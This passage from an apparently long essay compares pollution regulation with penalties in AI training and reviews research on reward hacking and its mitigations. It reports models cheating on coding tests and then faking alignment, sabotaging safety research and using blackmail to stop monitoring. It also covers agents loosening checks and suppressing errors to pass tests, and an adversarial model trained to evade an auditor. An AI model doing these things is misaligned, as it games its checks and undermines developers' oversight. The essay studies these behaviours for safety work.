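The earlier calculation for the plant under the air penalty, in which a high $\beta$ keeps the agent close to its original behavior, can show how much protection a norm gives. The table compares how often the agent pollutes the water after training if it starts by doing so for 1% of its units, as before, and if a norm lowers that starting rate to 0.01%.

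| Value of β | Started at 1% | Started at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 64.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 99.3% | 58% |

The norm prevents almost all pollution of the river under light or moderate training, but under hard training the agent still pollutes the water for most of its units. Real training runs are shorter than this idealized case, which makes the norm more effective because the agent may never try polluting the water. The danger is greatest when training is long enough for a few rare lapses to occur and be rewarded.

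The little direct evidence on how long norms last is discouraging. Korbak and others (2026), cited in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), tried to instil good conduct partway through a model's training and found that the effects often did not last through the later stages.

### When one kind of misconduct brings others

Training can also change norms that it does not directly target. Jose and Stastny describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others (2025), who used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, but they also misbehaved in ways that the training had not rewarded. They pretended to accept their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Changing the instructions during training to describe the cheating as acceptable prevented most of this wider misconduct, although the models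 still cheated.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a freely available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with tests deliberately written so that a correct program would fail, and told it about ways to cheat. They then measured misconduct in unrelated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system and another where it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly worse on a combined measure of misconduct. Those whose instructions called cheating acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

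The effect of the instructions may depend on the model or the set-up. Golechha and others (2026) found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct behind contextual triggers, so a model that passes its tests may still misbehave elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny also tried using about 56,000 artificial documents to teach the model that cheating is acceptable before it learned to cheat. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about a norm are therefore an unreliable guide to how later training will change its behaviour.

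These experiments matter for displacement because they suggest that a penalty may teach the model what kind of agent to be, as well as change the score of one action. If cheating brings other misconduct with it, stopping the cheating may prevent the rest, which would make cheating and other misconduct complements. Jose and Stastny provide some evidence for this, since models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed neither cheated nor became worse in other ways. But closing a loophole removes the option to cheat, whereas a penalty only deducts points for cheating, and none of these experiments tested a penalty.

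The role of the instructions suggests that the same penalty could have different side effects depending on how the developer presents it. An agent that loses points for breaking a vase might learn to be careful with other people's belongings, but it might learn only to avoid vases if its instructions describe the penalties as just the rules of a game.

Complementarity can also make a partial penalty more harmful. If a penalty on air pollution pushes the plant agent towards polluting the river, and training then rewards that pollution, the agent could also become more willing to falsify its emissions records, even if doing so earned it no points.

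## Whether adaptive enforcement has a counterpart in AI training

Even an agent without scruples can displace harm only until the rule-maker responds. How much it displaces therefore depends on how quickly people notice the harm and what they do next. Regulators extend rules, watch bad performers more closely, and punish repeat violations more heavily. The leakage estimates for firms come from industries where regulators could do all of this. If AI training has nothing comparable, those estimates will tend to understate how much harm agents displace.

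### Escalation, discretion and new rules

The EPA treats repeat polluters more harshly than first offenders. It can designate a plant with serious or repeated air violations a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models plants that decide when to invest in cleaner equipment while a regulator tracks their record, and fits the model to American data. It estimates that if the EPA ignored a plant's history but collected the same total in fines, the damage from air pollution would be 164% higher. This figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on plants weighing future costs roughly as the model assumes.

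Regulators also choose whom to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, that doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants. Compliance rose only slightly, which the paper attributes to poor targeting, because the extra visits went to plants at random. When the regulator used its own judgment, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The paper's model implies that an inspection chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about each plant's emissions.

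Both studies concern pollution that the rules already covered. When displaced pollution falls outside the rules, regulators can't fine plants for it, so escalation and targeting do little until someone rewrites the rules. Rewriting them is usually slow, as EPA's delays over scrubber wastewater and the monitoring calendar showed. The new rules also have to cover the right thing, as the simulated cap on whole Chinese conglomerates did.

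### Deterrence and correction

Regulators' responses reduce harm through deterrence and correction. Deterrence restrains firms that expect future sanctions. Correction closes a gap after someone has used it, and works whether or not anyone expected it.

Suppose breaking a rule saves a plant 3 points this year and brings a fine of 2. It also puts the plant on a watch list, and the extra inspections and paperwork will take away another 2 points next year. A manager who considers only this year breaks the rule and gains a point, while one who looks ahead complies because she expects breaking it to lose her a point overall.

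Deterrence can also reduce displacement into harms that no rule covers yet. Suppose a plant needs a new drain before it can pollute the river, and the drain takes three years to pay for itself. If the regulator's record of writing new rules leads the manager to expect one on river pollution within two years, she won't build the drain, even if the regulator never writes that rule.

Reinforcement learning normally has no equivalent of the deterrent effect of adaptive enforcement, because training scores each answer with the penalties in force at that step. If an answer at step 40 exploits a gap and the designer responds by closing it at step 45, that answer still earned its full reward, and training has already made similar answers more likely.

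A designer could build some deterrence into a single long task. If an early violation reduced the reward for every later step, training would discourage that violation, because training generally scores the whole attempt. Language models can also respond to a written threat, as the agents in the shared-codebase experiment did, but those agents knew exactly what the penalty covered. Deterring an agent from unlisted harms would require it to anticipate, and care about, what its designers will object to later.

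### Penalties written while the model trains

The closest counterpart to a regulator that rewrites its rules is Dynalize, a method described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). It starts from an ordinary reward model. Every five training steps, a second language model, the proposer, reads 32 recent answers along with their scores and the penalties already in force. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above average for their prompt, because training reinforces those answers. The inspectors in Gujarat used their discretion in a similar way, going where they expected the most pollution.

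If the proposer finds the same flaw in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a penalty with a short description. Another check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it, and each round adds at most one. A smaller model then judges every answer in training against all the active penalties. The reward is

$$r = \text{reward model's score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

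so an answer that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, below a plainer answer that scores 0.6 and triggers none. When none of the sampled answers triggers a penalty any longer, Dynalize retires it. All of this runs in the background, so training never has to wait for a new rule.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on two tasks that no program can grade. A model with 35 billion parameters replied to patients as a counsellor in one task and wrote short stories in the other. The reward model for counselling was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. For each task, they compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone for 200 steps, and measured quality with a separate benchmark. The end scores in the table are averages over the last 50 steps.

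| Training | Counselling (scale of 1 to 6) | Creative writing (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, best point | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward model alone, end | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize, best point | 3.92 | 62.1 |
| Dynalize, end | 3.84 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the quality of the answers peaked and then fell. Eventually about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. Dynalize ended with a lower reward-model score but better answers. The same model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, which could have biased the result, but when two other models graded the same counselling conversations, the gaps were at least as large. The comparison appears to use only one run of each method per task, so the exact sizes of the gaps are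 uncertain.

The comparison run needed to test for displacement exists in this case, because one model was trained on the reward model alone, without penalties. At the end of training, its counselling replies averaged more than four of the flaws on the final list, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The counselling benchmark also rates five broader qualities, including clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, and Dynalize scored higher on all five. If the penalties displaced harm, they moved it to something that neither the flaw list nor the benchmark ratings cover.

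#### Old habits under new names

In the counselling run, Dynalize added 20 penalties over 200 steps. Five of them, at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, were for much the same habit, lecturing the patient about why a technique works. This could be the pattern that Arbital's article predicted and that SocioHack's patches produced. But common habits never quite disappeared under Dynalize, so the proposer may have repeatedly flagged the same remaining lectures in different words.

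If several penalties describe one habit, a single lecture can trigger more than one of them, and triggering all five would deduct 2.5 points instead of 0.5. Dynalize may therefore have escalated its penalties for a persistent fault by accident, although its formal design includes no escalation. In creative writing, a penalty on excessive length was added at step 25, later retired, and restored at step 45 with the same weight despite the model's earlier record. In a version of the counselling experiment where the model wrote up to four replies per conversation, showing the same flaw in all four drew no larger penalty than showing it once.

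Correction also came late. The habit of opening with "Okay" spread as fast under Dynalize as without it until an explicit penalty took effect. The penalty whose description mentions that opening was added at step 47, almost a quarter of the way through the run. An agent learning from live use would have opened its replies to patients this way until then. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only penalise what the model already does, so it can't prevent a flaw from appearing.

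### Fixing the reward model instead

Another option is to repair the reward model so that it stops rewarding the flaws. Baldo and colleagues tried this using what Dynalize had found in counselling. To the original 30,000 or so pairs of replies, they added about 15,000 new ones, each made up of a good reply that triggered no penalty and a reply that triggered at least one. Then they retrained the reward model and used it to train a new counsellor.

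Its score rose throughout training, while quality again rose and then fell. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with the new reward model, the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. The first model had padded its replies, whereas one of the new penalties was for closing a conversation with a curt "Night." Two old faults also came back: asking several questions at once, and repeating the patient's words before asking anything.

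This may be displacement caused by a correction, but the proposer works from a small random sample and might write a different list if someone repeated the original experiment. Nobody did, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the lists comes from retraining. A stronger test would count each new flaw in answers produced with both reward models.

The retrained reward model ranked 78.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78.5% for the original. A developer who looked only at ranking accuracy would have had no warning of the new faults. Lamparth and colleagues' theorem about fixed audit sets predicts this kind of failure to detect new faults.

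### Penalty weights that rise with violations

A few methods copy escalation more directly, by raising the weight on a fault when it becomes too common. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) test one in *IR³*, which repairs a model after its training has finished. They first reconstruct what the model seems to have learned to optimise, then split that reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects hacking. During further training, they adjust the penalty weight $\lambda$ on the hacking part after each update:

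$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{average hacking} - \text{ceiling})\bigr)$$

Suppose the ceiling is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If hacking averages 0.6, the weight rises by 0.2 per update. Once hacking drops to 0.1, the weight falls by 0.05 per update.

In a test on excessive caution, the method cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.8%. The model did not comply with more harmful requests, which would have been an obvious side effect. It refused 90.9% of them, compared with 89.8% before. A fixed penalty did about as well, with the model refusing 8.2% of harmless requests and 91.2% of harmful ones. The main benefit of the rising weight is that the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

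This differs from how the EPA treats repeat violators. Knowing that a second violation will bring a heavier penalty deters a plant manager from committing the first. In training, the higher weight only changes which answers score best from then on. The method also needs between 100 and 500 labelled examples of the fault, so it can increase the penalty for harms already listed but can't help find others.

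### Sending in a cheat first

Developers can also look for gaps before a model exploits them in an ordinary training run. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), mostly the same researchers, do this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train one model, the hacker, to score well by any means while escaping detection, and another, the auditor, to detect the hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When they train a third model, they multiply each reward by the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, usually after squaring that probability. With squaring, an answer rated 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one rated 20% likely keeps 4%.

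On one model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary training produced sycophantic answers in 67.6% of cases, and the rate of cheating on coding tests was 56.9%. The auditor reduced these rates to 36.4% and 18.4%. Using the hacker's output to retrain the reward model instead reduced them to 43.1% and 32.3%. The researchers froze the auditor before that training began, so it was a one-time fix like the retrained reward model, although they argue that the auditor differs because it works throughout training. The comparison suggests that the auditor makes better use of the same examples, but it doesn't test whether a changing rule works better than a fixed one.

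The faults also tended to move together, which is the more useful result for displacement. A hacker rewarded only for cheating on code became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%. An auditor trained only on overlong answers cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. Length and sycophancy behaved as complements in this setting, so a designer who catches one fault may reduce another that she hasn't noticed. By contrast, the fixed length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested left sycophancy unchanged. This may be because the auditor judges whether an answer earned its score honestly, whereas the fixed penalty only counts tokens.

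#### Exploit search in a large training run

A commercial developer has used a simpler version at scale. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training agents on coding and other computer tasks, where the agents sometimes earned their reward by finding a published answer. For example, when asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program, an agent would install a newer release and copy the repair. Before training, Xiaomi ran a dedicated agent to look for such shortcuts in every task. It found many that the engineers hadn't seen in earlier training. The engineers closed these shortcuts and repeated the search until the agent found none.

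Even so, some cheating continued during training. A grading model checked attempts as they came in, and any confirmed cheat scored zero. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but with about 25,000 attempts per step, that could still mean up to about 500 per step, plus any that went undetected.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what happens when leaks are fixed only after agents have exploited them. In one early run, coding agents exploited leaked solutions in 12.3% of attempts at one type of task. Those attempts made up 42.8% of all rewarded attempts, so nearly half of what training reinforced there was copying. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. The two projects used different tasks and ways of detecting cheating, so the contrast between 12.3% and 2% is only suggestive.

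Closing gaps can also work on models that have finished training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, in ordinary environments and in hardened ones with stricter checks and access to fewer files. Hardening cut the share of cases with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The count covers six kinds of exploit, so it would have included a shift from one to another. The most effective single measure removed only 41.5% of exploits, while the full set removed 87.7%, so models still exploited other gaps when only one type was closed.

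Hardening also has limits. Models that never cheated on the standard tasks cheated in 1% to 2% of cases on harder versions that offered the same shortcuts. According to the benchmark paper, hardening will probably bring diminishing returns unless the tests keep changing as models improve.

All of these methods look for reward hacking, so they can miss side effects such as a broken vase. Dynalize comes closest to covering these side effects, because its proposer could flag any bad habit that turns up in high-scoring answers. But the proposer is instructed to look for tricks that the reward model rewards, and the harm would have to be visible in the text.

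### What a developer can do and a regulator can't

A developer has several advantages over the EPA. She can stop a training run at any step, return to a copy of the model saved before the problem began, and train again with the gap closed, whereas nobody can return the Monongahela to its state before the scrubbers were installed. She can also compare runs with and without a new penalty.

An AI trainer can also measure far more than a regulator can. Dynalize judged all 512 answers at each step against every active penalty, while half the plants in Gujarat went a year without an inspection. About an eighth of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model went on grading. A correction in training also changes the policy behind every later answer, whereas a fine affects one company and perhaps, through press coverage, a few of its neighbours.

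However, judging every answer against known penalties is easier than discovering what the penalties should be. Dynalize's proposer saw only 32 of the 2,560 answers the model wrote between rounds. Suppose a flaw appears independently in 1% of answers. To catch it, the proposer must see it in answers to two different prompts in the same round, which would happen in about 4% of rounds. Over the run's roughly 40 rounds, the chance of catching it at least once is about 80%, assuming the proposer recognises it whenever it can. For a flaw in 0.1% of answers, the chance is about 2%. A designer could easily enlarge the sample, but this kind of correction is most likely to miss rare and serious harms.

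Regulators also learn about such harms when the victims complain or sue, as five states did over Hatfield's Ferry. They can do this without knowing what the rule covers, and a court can hear evidence of damage that no inspector was measuring. A simulated patient or test suite, by contrast, flags only the problems that somebody built it to flag.

Regulators' other advantage is that firms worry about future penalties. Training does not directly penalise an unlisted harm that the agent has never tried, however large the penalty would be if it did, although penalties on similar behaviour may generalise to that harm.

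A firm that anticipates enforcement can also evade it, as somebody evidently did with the six-day monitoring calendar. A policy that learns only from its current score doesn't plan around future penalties, but a language model that understood how its designers were correcting it might, and it could then learn to hide the behaviour they were looking for. Researchers trained the hacker in the auditing experiment to do this by rewarding it for avoiding detection.

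### Penalising lost options in general

If correction always arrives after the harm, a designer might prefer a penalty broad enough to cover harms that nobody has listed. The best-known early attempt is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Instead of naming vases and sockets, it penalises the agent for making situations impossible to reach. The reward is

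$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty and $d$ measures the lost options:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all possible world states, $s_t$ is the current state and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. $R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The sum then counts the states the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from the current state. Newly reachable states don't change the sum.

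In the earlier example of the robot with the box, suppose only the vase and the socket can change. Each is either intact or ruined, so there are four states, all reachable at the start. Breaking the vase rules out the two states in which it is intact, so $d$ is 2/4, or 0.5. Shorting the socket also gives 0.5. With no penalty, the straight path scored 15, the wall path 13 and the harmless one 11. If $\beta$ is 10, the first two drop to 10 and 8, and the robot takes the harmless path even though the designer never mentioned the vase or the socket.

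Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show that the choice of baseline causes problems. Using the starting state as the baseline produced the interference that Amodei and colleagues had warned about. In one world, the agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it can't be undone. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

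A third baseline compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes both problems but can miss delayed damage. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline already includes the fall. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both situations forward and compare what follows. Combining this baseline with the projections avoided the faults they tested for, though they don't present it as a complete solution.

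The formula still misses some harms. It gives every lost state the same weight, so losing a useless arrangement of the furniture counts as much as losing the only fire exit. In its simplest version, it also ignores any harm that leaves the same options open afterwards. In the chemical plant, method E keeps the neighbours awake, but only while the machines are running. Unless the designer's description of the world records the lost sleep, E incurs no penalty for it and still scores higher than the clean method. A penalty on irreversible change therefore covers more harms, but it can still cause displacement by pushing an agent towards reversible ones.

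Relative reachability also needs a list of every possible state, which is available for a grid world but not for an office. Later methods tried to avoid this requirement. One of them, attainable utility, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of relative reachability. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported good results in a much larger game using a single randomly generated goal.

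Some recent training of language-model agents pursues the same aim by using another model as a grader. When several of Xiaomi's coding agents pass the same tests, the grader ranks their work partly on whether it avoids unintended effects outside the task, and training favours the higher-ranked work. Xiaomi's audits found that models trained without this grader increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened checks on data and changed settings to pass the tests. Models trained with it made smaller changes and stayed closer to the request, though Xiaomi gives no figures for the difference. The grader also had access to every line an agent had changed, and such a complete record is rarely available for an agent that sends messages, spends money or runs a plant.
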